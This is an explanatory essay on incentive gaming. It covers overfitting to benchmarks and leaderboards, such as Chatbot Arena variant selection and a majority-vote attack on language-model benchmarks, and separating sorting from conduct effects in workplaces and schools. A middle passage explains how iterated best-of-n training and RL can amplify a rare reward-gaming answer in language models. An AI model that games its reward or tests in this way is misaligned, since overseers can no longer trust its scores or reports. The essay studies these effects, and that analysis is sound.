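On Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, contestants see their score on a public part of the test set throughout a competition, but a private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In one, contestants made 24,532 submissions against 59,657 public test items. For these numbers, the adaptive formula gives 0.64 and the fixed formula gives 0.013. Among the top 10% of submissions, public accuracy was about 0.01 higher than private accuracy.

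Gaps of this size were typical even among the best submissions. The exceptions mostly had unusual data, such as a public test set of only 90 items. In the most popular competitions, gaps too large to explain by chance were more common among top submissions than among teams' first attempts. Some adaptation therefore probably occurred, but it had little effect on accuracy.

Part of the explanation is that real models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues found that, among 66 image classifiers, two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Chance affects the test scores of similar models in similar ways, so trying many of them is like trying fewer independent ones. The number of labels also matters. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that worst-case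 overfitting is milder when a task has many labels instead of two.

Another explanation, from Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, is that researchers mostly react to clear improvements on the best score so far, which reveals little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026) argue in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection weakens when a leaderboard reports many criteria, because a model can then be the best in many ways. They attacked four language model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote. Each submission sent every prompt to one of two language models at random, and a final submission combined the earlier ones by vote. The final submission falsely appeared to be the best model in 49% of trials when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, and in 95% when the attacker saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had dominated.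 The attacks used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development comes close to this.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of selecting on a test set with training on it. The researchers trained 36,000 models with randomly chosen settings, such as how fast the model learns. From each batch of 30, they picked one model by its score on the test set and one by its score on a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, the two picks did equally well on the test set in 48% of batches, nearly always because they were the same model. In 20 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and model type in the main results, the average advantage of picking on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of model types barely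 changed with the set used for picking. When the researchers trained models directly on the test items, accuracy reached 98.9% to 100%.

This compares mild selection with extreme adaptation. Luck can raise the best score among thirty settings only a little, while a neural network has enough adjustable weights to memorize a whole test set. But developers face roughly this choice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some publicly released base models can reproduce complete test questions and answers from common benchmarks. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowers some models' scores substantially and changes their ranking.

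### Both routes on one leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that developers could use Chatbot Arena for both selection and adaptation. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

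The selection came from private testing. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 variants anonymously, and it didn't have to publish the scores of those it dropped. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to measure how much a provider can gain from luck. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

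LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlap. The 17-point difference is therefore ordinary noise, but a provider exploits that noise by keeping the best of several scores. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle how much the provider gains, because their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Its own simulation puts the gain at about 11 points for the best of 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each.

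A rough calculation supports the lower figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such ratings is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. This advantage also fades as people cast new votes after the model's release.

New votes can't remove every kind of error. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's operators, distinguishes a lucky variant from one that voters actually prefer, and says that finding the second is part of a benchmark's purpose. That defense is fair if the goal is to measure what Arena voters like, but less so if the goal is to measure general usefulness. A variant might win votes with a chatty style that doesn't help people with their work, and further votes would only confirm its high rating.

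On a benchmark with fixed questions, two copies of a model that always answers the same way get the same score, so testing the second copy adds no chance of a lucky result. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimate that 27 related variants would give a provider as many chances to be lucky as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Their correction assumes a fixed set of variants and doesn't cover variants that a developer built in response to earlier scores. Chance is often a bigger problem than hidden testing. On another leaderboard, 391 of 394 gaps between neighboring models were too small to rule out chance even if nobody had tested variants in private.

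The adaptation came from training on Arena data. Developers whose models appear in the Arena can collect the prompts people enter, and 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. They compared these models with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts with an AI judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

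| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If these had been Arena votes, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would have been worth about 200 rating points, many times what luck can add. LMArena replies that ArenaHard, with its fixed prompts and AI judge, differs from the Arena, so the gain on the Arena could be smaller. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from gaming. The flat MMLU scores show that the models didn't become more knowledgeable, but a model can get better at answering people's questions without learning new facts.

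The two routes are also connected, because a provider that tests more variants gets more data to train on. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, providers can still test several unreleased variants, and Arena shares conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. Arena now marks a score as preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes. This addresses variants that scored well by chance, but not training on Arena data.

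### Copying the winners

Poor methods can spread even when nobody responds to a score, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of 100 honest laboratories. Each lab's effort to avoid false positives is a number between 1 and 100, and the chance that the lab starts a study in a given step is

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

Labs detect 80% of true hypotheses whatever their effort. Their false positive rate is

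0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × effort)

One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result but no negative ones. The formulas give the following results for a lab at the starting effort of 75 and a lab at the minimum effort.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in each step | 62.5% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Papers per 100 steps | 7.8 | 68 |
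| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as much. It also makes more true discoveries, 8 per 100 steps instead of 5, but they are mixed in with 60 false ones.

In each step, the simulation draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most credit for its publications founds a new lab. The new lab copies its parent's effort, with a 1% chance of a random change, typically about one point. Every lab starts with an effort of 75, so choosing the most productive of the original labs would only reward luck. Over many generations, though, small reductions accumulate until effort reaches the bottom of the scale.

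Effort still collapsed when Smaldino and McElreath let labs publish replications of earlier findings and set the original lab's penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the payoff for a new finding. Fixing replications at 50% of all studies only slowed the decline. In a simpler version without inheritance, enough replication gave careful labs a higher average payoff than careless ones, but the highest payoffs still went to careless labs that had avoided getting caught. The highest payoffs matter more than the average because the most successful labs start the new ones.

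The evidence that this has happened in real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioral sciences published between 1960 and 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over time despite repeated warnings. The result fits a process that keeps rewarding poor methods, but it would also fit scientists deliberately cutting corners. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that the truth is probably a mixture.

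Evolutionary search does the same thing deliberately. It scores a set of candidates, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. Suppose candidates' proxy scores are normally distributed and a developer wants one 10 standard deviations above the average. Finding it by selection alone would take about 10²³ candidates. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If its modified copies vary as much as the original candidates did, the best of 100 copies is about 2.5 higher still, and the search reaches 10 after four generations and 400 candidates. As with the labs, the process as a whole is adaptation because each generation inherits from the last, and it finds exploits as efficiently as it finds improvements.

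Training a model on its own best-of-n answers has a similar effect. In each round, the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate the answers that best-of-n selects, and the next round samples from the new model. If the imitation is perfect, the first round turns the base policy into best-of-n, the second turns it into best-of-n^2, and after r rounds the model behaves like best-of-n^r. The table shows the probability of a gaming answer that always gets the top score and starts at one in a million, with n = 10.

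| Rounds | Samples per prompt so far | Equivalent best-of-n | Probability of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50 | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 60 | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 7 | 70 | 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Within a round, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely, as with any best-of-10 selection. But while gaming is rare, its odds grow about tenfold each round, so they compound as they do in RL. The KL divergence also keeps rising, by about 2.3 nats a round.

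Real imitation is imperfect, and as in RL, the model can't learn an exploit that it never samples. With 10,000 prompts, the first round produces 100,000 answers, which have only about a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-million exploit. But fine-tuning can spread an exploit to prompts where it never appeared, which best-of-n cannot do. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the few gamed solutions that got through the filter were enough to cause gaming in later RL.

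## Separating who is hired from how they behave in organizations

A sales bonus can increase gaming by changing who works at a firm (the sorting effect) and how the same people behave (the conduct effect). More careful hiring can limit the sorting effect but does little about the conduct effect, so it helps to know the size of each.

### Three parts of one increase

Suppose a firm has pushy and careful salespeople who all make the same number of sales, and a sale counts as gamed if the customer didn't need it. Before the bonus, 20% of the staff are pushy and game 30% of their sales, while the other 80% are careful and game 5%. The average gaming rate is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.10. After the bonus, 40% are pushy and game 50% of their sales, while the careful 60% game 10%, which raises the average by 0.16 to 0.26.

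To split this increase, we can change one thing at a time:

| | Old conduct | New conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Old staff mix | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| New staff mix | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Changing only the staff mix raises the average gaming rate from 0.10 to 0.15, so the sorting effect is 0.05. Changing only the conduct raises it from 0.10 to 0.18, so the conduct effect is 0.08. Together these account for 0.13 of the total rise of 0.16, and the remaining 0.03 is the interaction. It arises because the bonus attracted more pushy salespeople, who raised their gaming rate by 20 percentage points, while careful ones raised theirs by only 5.

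For any number of groups, the formulas are:

sorting = sum over groups of (change in share) × (old rate)

conduct = sum over groups of (old share) × (change in rate)

interaction = sum over groups of (change in share) × (change in rate)

If an analyst reports only sorting and conduct, sorting accounts for 31% of the increase when the interaction is added to conduct and 50% when it is added to sorting. The interaction can also be negative, for example if the newcomers already game as much as they can and so cannot respond.

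The split only makes sense if the bonus doesn't change which group a person belongs to. Suppose nobody joins or leaves, and an analyst labels as pushy anyone who games more than 20% of their sales in a given year. If the bonus leads someone to cross that line, they will look like a new pushy employee, and a conduct effect will look like a sorting effect. To avoid this, the analyst can label people by how they behaved before the bonus, or follow each person individually.

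A firm normally observes only two of the four cells, the 0.10 before the bonus and the 0.26 after it. To separate the effects, researchers have to fill in the other two.

### Following the same workers at Safelite

The classic study is by the economist Edward Lazear, who studied a pay change at Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. During 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates of about $20 per piece of glass, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. In the version published in 2000, output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the gain came from the same workers producing more, and about half from changes in who worked there.

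*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996), an earlier version of the paper, explains the method. Safelite's computers recorded how much glass each installer fitted, and the data cover 3,707 installers over 19 months. Because the company phased in piece rates, most installers worked under both pay systems.

Lazear compared the logarithm of daily output under the two systems, controlling for month and year, and found a difference of 0.36. When he gave each installer a separate baseline, so that only changes in the same person's output counted, the difference fell to 0.20, which is the conduct effect. He reports these figures as gains of 36% and 20%, but as differences in logarithms they correspond to gains of about 43% and 22%, which are close to the published result.

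This method gives only an approximate value for the top right cell of the table, because it can follow only the people who stay. Suppose 20 careful employees leave the 100-person sales firm and 20 pushy ones replace them. Among the 80 who stay, the average gaming rate rises by 0.0875, from 0.1125 to 0.20. This is slightly more than the true conduct effect of 0.08, because the people who left would have responded less than average. An analyst using this method would attribute 55% of the total increase to conduct and the rest to sorting, so the sorting share would include most of the interaction.

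The remainder can also include factors unrelated to sorting. Safelite introduced piece rates in lower-wage areas first, and Lazear notes that if it had started with its best installers, the first comparison would have overstated the benefit of piece rates.

Departures provide more direct evidence of sorting. After the change, productive installers became less likely to leave relative to unproductive ones. The evidence on new hires is less clear. Under piece rates, they fitted 3.00 pieces of glass a day, compared with 3.17 for installers hired before the change. But they were less experienced, and Lazear estimates that a year's experience under piece rates raised output by far more than this gap.

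The same change in pay can affect different behaviors by different routes. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60%, but they hardly changed for any given installer. Nearly all of the fall came from sorting, as people who took a lot of sick leave left and people who took little replaced them. So even though the change in output came half from sorting and half from installers changing their behavior, we can't assume that gaming would split the same way.

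Safelite's installers also had little to gain from gaming. The obvious way to game a piece rate is to rush, but a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon. The installer then had to buy the new glass and fit it unpaid. Under another Safelite system, a randomly chosen colleague did the repair unpaid, and colleagues put pressure on anyone who caused too many repairs. These rules kept the number of windows fitted a fairly good measure of what the company wanted.

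### Randomizing the advertisement and then the contract

*Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2020) covers all four cells with an experiment that compared two contracts for primary school teachers in Rwanda. One paid a bonus of 100,000 Rwandan francs, about 15% of a year's salary, to the top 20% of teachers in each district. The other paid every teacher an extra 20,000 francs, so the average cost was the same. Half of a teacher's performance score came from pupils' test results, and the other half from attendance, lesson planning and observed teaching.

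The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers divided the jobs into 18 labor markets, each covering one district and one group of subjects. They randomly chose seven markets in which to advertise performance pay and seven in which to advertise the fixed wage. The other four had a mixture.
2. Once the new teachers were in their posts, the researchers randomly assigned the 164 schools to a contract, whatever the advertisement had promised. Performance pay went to 85 schools and the fixed wage to 79.

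Some teachers who had applied for performance pay therefore received a fixed wage, and some who had applied for a fixed wage received performance pay. To prevent anyone from losing money, every new recruit also received 80,000 francs for staying to the end of the year. A teacher who had hoped to win 100,000 francs but was given the fixed wage still got 100,000 in total. Nobody refused the new contract.

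Comparing teachers who answered different advertisements but worked under the same contract gives the sorting effect, because they differ only in how they were attracted to the job. Comparing teachers who answered the same kind of advertisement but worked under different contracts gives the conduct effect. The table shows pupils' learning in the second year, in standard deviations, relative to pupils whose teachers applied for and received the fixed wage.

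| | Received fixed wage | Received performance pay |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for fixed wage | 0 | 0.18 |
| Applied for performance pay | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The interaction is −0.04, so there is no sign that performance pay attracted people who responded to it more strongly, but the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.13). The main analysis omits the interaction and gives a conduct effect of 0.16 standard deviations and a sorting effect of 0.04, for a total of 0.20. The conduct effect would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile.

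The conduct effect is well supported, but the confidence interval for the sorting effect runs from −0.05 to 0.16, so sorting could have no effect or one as large as the main estimate of the conduct effect. The first-year estimate of sorting was slightly negative. Departures don't explain the gains either, because about 80% of new recruits stayed into the second year under both contracts.

Performance pay did attract people who gave less in a version of the dictator game, an experiment in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money. Each recruit received 2,000 francs and could spend any part of it on school supplies for pupils. Those who had answered advertisements for performance pay gave about 10 percentage points less than the others. Yet they taught at least as well, and there was no clear difference in their ability to grade a pupil's exam paper. The amount a recruit gave also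 poorly predicted how much their pupils learned.

At the end of the study, teachers who had worked under performance pay gave about 4 percentage points less than those on the fixed wage, after adjusting for what each had given at the start. This is weak evidence that a bonus might change the trait researchers use to identify sorting, so they need to measure that trait before people experience the bonus, as Leaver and colleagues did.

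### Why a gain in test scores could still hide gaming

The Rwandan experiment clearly separates who was hired from how they behaved, but it doesn't separate learning from gaming. The same pupil tests helped to decide the bonuses and served as the researchers' measure of learning. A teacher who drilled pupils for the test at the expense of everything else would have improved both their chance of a bonus and the measured learning. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the researchers could use a separate gold model to detect when the proxy had become misleading.

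Leaver and colleagues made the tests hard to game. They chose the pupils at random, using a class list from the start of the first year so that teachers couldn't drop weak pupils before the test. At the end of that year, they also tested some pupils who hadn't taken the first test, in case teachers concentrated on those who had. Teachers competed on the progress of pupils with similar starting levels, so a strong class was no advantage.

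The measures of teaching varied in how easily a teacher could game them. Teachers on performance pay were present 8 percentage points more often. The attendance result is fairly convincing because inspectors arrived unannounced and the head teacher had to show them that the teacher was there. Observed teaching also improved by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, but an observer sat in the classroom for the whole lesson, and Leaver and colleagues acknowledge that teachers may have taught better only while someone was watching. They also didn't measure other aspects of pupils' development, so they can't rule out that teachers neglected these to concentrate on what counted toward the bonus.

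An experiment on gaming could use the same two stages but would need a measure of the target that had no effect on anyone's pay. In the sales example, the firm could ask a random sample of customers a few months later whether they needed what they bought. With that measure in all four cells, the firm could calculate the sorting effect, the conduct effect and their interaction for gaming.

### Letting people choose a contract

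Tahir Andrabi and Christina Brown's experiment with teachers in Pakistan combined contract choice with randomization. In this kind of design, people first say which contract they want and are then randomly assigned one. Their choices show whom each contract appeals to, while the random assignment shows how people with the same preference behave under different contracts.

Suppose the sales firm did this, and all the pushy salespeople chose the bonus while all the careful ones chose a fixed salary. Among those who chose the bonus, the gaming rate would be 0.30 for those put on a salary and 0.50 for those given the bonus. Among those who chose a salary, it would be 0.05 on a salary and 0.10 on the bonus. The firm would then know all four gaming rates and how much more strongly the pushy group responds to the bonus.

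The firm still wouldn't know how the bonus would change the mix of staff, because choosing between two contracts at the same employer is a different decision from taking a new job or leaving an old one. To find that out, it would also need data on who applies, joins and leaves.

One part of the Pakistani research comes closer to measuring gaming than the Safelite or Rwandan studies do. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) compared bonuses based on test scores with bonuses based on the principal's evaluation. Pupils of teachers whose bonuses depended on test scores did worse on measures other than tests. Teachers' attendance rose when bonuses depended on the principal's evaluation, while the quality of teaching fell under test-based bonuses.

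The test score is the proxy, and the other outcomes measure part of the target that the test misses. The results suggest that test-based pay shifted effort away from outcomes schools care about but don't test. Andrabi and Brown attribute most of the difference between the two kinds of bonus to this distortion and to noise in how well each bonus tracked a teacher's effort. This is evidence about how teachers behave, but it compares two kinds of incentive and doesn't show what happens as one kind gets stronger.

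### When a bonus attracts the wrong people

*Incentives and Selection* (Castro-Pires and Georgiadis, 2026) shows that stronger incentives don't necessarily attract better workers, though economists have often assumed that they do, since skilled people gain more from them. In the paper's model, people apply for a job if it is worth more to them than their best alternative. Applicants then take an imperfect screening test, which skilled people pass more often, and the firm hires at random from those who pass. A change in pay improves the workforce only if the number of skilled applicants rises by a larger *percentage* than the number of unskilled ones.

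Suppose there are 100 skilled and 100 unskilled potential applicants, and in each group the amounts they could earn elsewhere are evenly spread between £30,000 and £50,000 a year. The firm introduces a bonus that is worth twice as much to skilled workers as to unskilled ones.

| | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the job before the bonus | £36,000 | £32,000 |
| Applicants before | 30 | 10 |
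| Value of the job after the bonus | £40,000 | £34,000 |
| Applicants after | 50 | 20 |
| Increase in applicants | 67% | 100% |

The bonus attracts 20 more skilled applicants and only 10 more unskilled ones, but the skilled share of applicants falls from 75% to 71%. The unskilled group grows by a larger percentage because so few unskilled people applied before.

The direction of the change does not depend on how many people in the population are skilled or how accurate the screening test is. A more accurate test raises the skilled share of hires, but does so both before and after the bonus.

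A firm can be certain of improving its workforce only if the new contract makes the job better for skilled people and worse for unskilled ones. If the job becomes better for both groups, there is always some distribution of alternatives under which the workforce gets worse. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis point out that firms often avoid making anyone worse off. Safelite, for example, planned to cut its guaranteed wage by 30% but kept it unchanged because it feared workers would quit or unionize.

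In Lazear's model, such a guarantee helps sorting. The least productive installers stay on the guaranteed wage, so the job is no more attractive to them than before, while the most productive can earn more. He adds that if everyone benefited from the piece rate, the firm might also attract less able people, and average ability could fall. Good sorting at Safelite therefore doesn't show that a bonus that benefits everyone will improve sorting too.

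Castro-Pires and Georgiadis show that a firm can tell whether its workforce has improved without knowing what alternatives its applicants have, which firms rarely know. If the share of applicants who pass the screening test rises, the workforce has improved, and if the share falls, it has got worse. Suppose that 80% of skilled and 40% of unskilled applicants in the example pass. Before the bonus, 28 of the 40 applicants pass, or 70%. After the bonus, 48 of the 70 pass, or 69%, and the skilled share of those hired falls from 86% to 83%.

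The firm needs only the overall pass rate to learn the direction of the change. To calculate its size, it also needs to know how often each group passes:

skilled share of hires = [s / (s − u)] × [(A − u) / A]

Here, s is the pass rate of skilled applicants, u is the pass rate of unskilled ones, and A is the overall pass rate. The firm can run this check before it trains anyone or sees their work.

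### From skill to readiness to game

The same reasoning should apply to people's willingness to game, but this is an inference. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis model skill, and neither their paper nor the experiments with teachers tests the idea for gaming. If it holds, a bonus worsens gaming through sorting only if it increases the number of pushy applicants by a larger percentage than the number of careful ones.

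In the sales example, the ratio of pushy to careful staff rises from 1:4 to 2:3, which is 2.67 times as high. If the firm hired all its staff this way, and each group's chance of passing the screening test stayed the same, a 50% rise in careful applicants would require the number of pushy applicants to quadruple.

A bonus that pushy people can earn more easily doesn't necessarily raise their share of applicants. Suppose the skilled applicants in the earlier table were pushy and the unskilled ones were careful. The bonus would be worth twice as much to the pushy group, yet the pushy share of applicants would fall from 75% to 71%. The bonus could still increase gaming by changing how people behave, even as it reduced gaming by changing who applies.

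The pass-rate test is harder to apply to gaming than to skill because the firm first has to know which group passes more often. If the screening test is a thorough reference check, careful people may do better, and a falling pass rate would be a warning, but if it is a sales role-play, pushy people may do better, and the same fall would be good news.

Each group's pass rate also has to stay the same when pay changes. Suppose 80% of careful applicants and 40% of pushy ones pass, and the pushy share of applicants rises from 20% to 40%. The overall pass rate should fall from 72% to 64%, and the firm would correctly conclude that its applicant pool had worsened. But if the bonus makes the job valuable enough for pushy applicants to learn how to pass the test, 70% of them may pass instead of 40%. The overall rate then rises to 76%, and the firm wrongly concludes that its applicants have improved.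 The check works only if applicants, like the passers-by on Alice's corner, can't prepare for the screening test.

In Rwanda, performance pay attracted recruits who were less generous in a dictator game, but neither training college results nor the grading exercise showed a clear difference. A firm that screened only for skill would have missed the change. The dictator game measures generosity, though, and experiments on cheating measure honesty more directly.

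### One size of bonus gives one point on a curve

None of these studies measured a gaming curve. Lazear measured output, turnover and sick leave, and Leaver and colleagues measured learning, skill, motivation and teaching. Each also compared a single incentive scheme with fixed pay, so even data on gaming would have shown the sorting and conduct effects at only one level of pressure, not how they change as the bonus grows.

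In theory, the two effects should grow differently. Lazear (2003), in *Output-Based Pay*, considers an investor who can't tell whether a manager's proposed project will make money, although the manager knows. Suppose the manager could earn £50,000 elsewhere, and the investor offers £50,000 plus 1% of the project's profit or loss. If the project will lose £1 million, the manager would earn only £40,000 and would turn down the offer. If it will make £1 million, the manager would earn £60,000 and would accept. Even a 0.1% share would screen out every losing project, so a larger share can't improve the sorting.

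A tiny share of profits is enough to sort managers completely, but their effort keeps increasing with the share. With a 1% share, work that would add £1,000 to profits earns the manager only £10, so the manager has little reason to do it. In the simplest version of the theory, in which managers don't mind risk, they put in the right amount of effort only if they receive 100% of any extra profit.

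Lazear's model is about honest effort and managers who know exactly how a project will turn out, so applying it to gaming is another inference. If gaming follows a similar pattern, even a small bonus could attract most of the people ready to game, and larger bonuses would mainly change how people behave once hired. A firm could then find that gaming is mostly due to who joins when the bonus is small, but mostly due to how employees behave when it is large.

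## How gaming by people changes with the strength of incentives

A simple threshold model predicts how gaming might grow with the size of a bonus. Suppose each employee starts to game once the bonus exceeds a personal threshold, which depends on their conscience, their fear of getting caught and how much they need the money. In a fixed workforce, the share of employees who game at a given bonus is then the share whose thresholds lie below it, so the gaming curve is the cumulative distribution of thresholds.

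In the table, thresholds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, in units of, say, £1,000 a year. The original staff have a mean threshold of 3. A bonus may also attract people who game more readily and drive away people who don't. The last column shows the result if this lowers the mean to 2.

| Reward | Share gaming, original staff | Share gaming, after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% |
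| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 84% |
| 4 | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | 98% | 99.9% |

Among the original staff, raising the reward from 2 to 3 increases the share who game by 34 percentage points, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases it by only 14. After sorting, staff game as much at each reward as the original staff would at a reward one unit higher. At a reward of 3, sorting therefore adds another 34 points, but at 5 it adds only 2, because nearly all the original staff already game at that reward.

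### Why sorting should show up later

Employees can change their behavior on the day a bonus changes, but the mix of staff changes only as people leave and join. Suppose a firm raises the reward from 2 to 3, and gaming among existing staff jumps from 16% to 50%. If people then leave at random and their replacements have a mean threshold of 2, gaming keeps rising at a rate that depends on turnover.

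| Years after the change | Gaming with 10% turnover a year | Gaming with 30% turnover a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 60% |
| 3 | 59% | 72% |
| 5 | 64% | 78% |

Sorting works faster if honest employees are the first to leave. But gaming can also rise slowly because people need time to learn how to do it and may copy each other, so a slow rise isn't proof of sorting.

### Lying for money in the laboratory

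*Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* (Kaushik, Singh and Chakravarty, 2022) reports a case in which a larger reward made people more honest, which the threshold model assumes never happens. In the experiment, 284 students in the Delhi area had five minutes to attempt ten puzzles. The students didn't know that none of the puzzles had a solution, so anyone who reported solving one was over-reporting. All the students received 250 rupees, and some also earned 50 rupees (about $2.80 in local purchasing power) for each puzzle they said they had solved. Some shredded their sheets before reporting, while others handed them in.

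| | Share who over-reported | Average puzzles claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Handed in sheets, flat pay | 58% | 1.58 |
| Handed in sheets, paid per puzzle | 37% | 0.67 |
| Shredded sheets, flat pay | 63% | 1.58 |
| Shredded sheets, paid per puzzle | 59% | 1.39 |

Average over-reporting never exceeded 16% of the ten puzzles, and nobody claimed to have solved all ten. Pay per puzzle more than halved over-reporting among students who handed in their sheets, but made no clear difference among those who shredded them. More than half of the students on flat pay lied even though it earned them nothing, perhaps to look clever. In the model's terms, their thresholds were below zero. Adding money may have made the same lie feel more like theft, especially when someone could check the sheets. But the experiment only compares pay per puzzle with flat pay, so it doesn't show how over-reporting varies across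 different rates per puzzle.

Experiments with more levels of pay also give little evidence that gaming rises steadily with incentives. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies covering about 44,000 people in 47 countries. Participants privately saw a random result, such as a die roll, and usually earned more for reporting a higher one. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If honest reports earned 50 cents on average and the best report earned a dollar, people would take home about 62 cents. Raising the payoff as much as 500-fold made little difference to their reports.

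In some experiments, gaming increases with the incentive only up to a point. Kaushik and colleagues describe one by Balasubramanian and others, in which people reported the results of six coin flips. Over-reporting rose as payment increased from $0.50 to $3.00 per success, then fell at higher payments.

A model from Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, explains how this could happen. Each person has a fixed moral cost of lying, which works like a threshold. There is also a cost that grows with the payoff, because people worry more about their reputation when they take more. Finally, people lie more readily if they believe that others are lying. Suppose these forces combine so that the share of liars is

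0.3 + 0.1 × reward − 0.01 × reward²

The share is 39% at a reward of 1, rises to 55% at a reward of 5, and falls to 30% at a reward of 10. If the second cost instead grows in proportion to the reward, the share rises or falls steadily, depending on whether the gain from lying grows faster than the cost.

Le Maux and colleagues had 560 people report numbers they had seen on a screen, over 20 rounds. The highest number paid €0.60, €6 or €24, depending on the group. Lying was about equally common in the €0.60 and €6 groups but much less common in the €24 group. The computer recorded which number each person had seen, so participants may have worried about looking dishonest despite facing no penalty. When Kajackaite and Gneezy ran a version in which nobody could check, lying did increase with pay, though not steadily. It rose at $5, fell at $20 and rose again at $50.

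Whether gaming appears to rise or fall with stronger incentives can also depend on how researchers measure it. In one experiment in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, people over-claimed by an average of 31p out of a possible £3. In another, they over-claimed by an average of £3.25 out of £50. The amount rose about tenfold, but as a share of the maximum it fell from 10.3% to 6.5%. The two experiments used different tasks, so they aren't a clean test of higher stakes.

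These results may not carry over to sales bonuses, because most of the experiments involved taking money from a researcher without misleading anyone else. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, also covers games in which one player can profit by deceiving another. According to Le Maux and colleagues, it confirms that higher pay increases lying in these games but not in simple reporting tasks. Selling someone an unnecessary product is more like the deception games. However, players' choices in those games also depend on how they feel about earning more than the other person, so the increase may not reflect only their willingness to lie.

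### Teachers who altered test answers

Stronger evidence that incentives increase gaming comes from schools. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on standardized tests in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. They looked for classes that showed both a large jump in scores, followed by an unusually small gain or a fall the next year, and a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many students giving the same answers to a block of hard questions.

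In 2002, the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented cheating. In the classes that Jacob and Levitt thought most likely to have cheated, reading scores had risen by 28.8 points since the previous year, but they fell by 16.2 points on the retest. Classes with large gains and no suspicious answers kept their gains.

The incentive to cheat changed in 1996, when Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading. Staff at these schools could lose their jobs if results didn't improve. The city also stopped automatically moving students up a grade. In classes whose past scores were one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the probability of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65. Together, these increases are about as large as the average rate across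 all classes, 1.1% on the strict measure Jacob and Levitt used here. Cheating did not significantly increase in classes one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk from either policy.

In the threshold model, a small increase in pressure can double the rate of a rare kind of gaming. If 1.1% of teachers cheat, raising the reward by about 0.27 standard deviations increases the rate to 2.2%. The same increase would take a rate of 50% to only 61%. A large percentage increase in a rare kind of gaming therefore doesn't mean that most people are sensitive to incentives.

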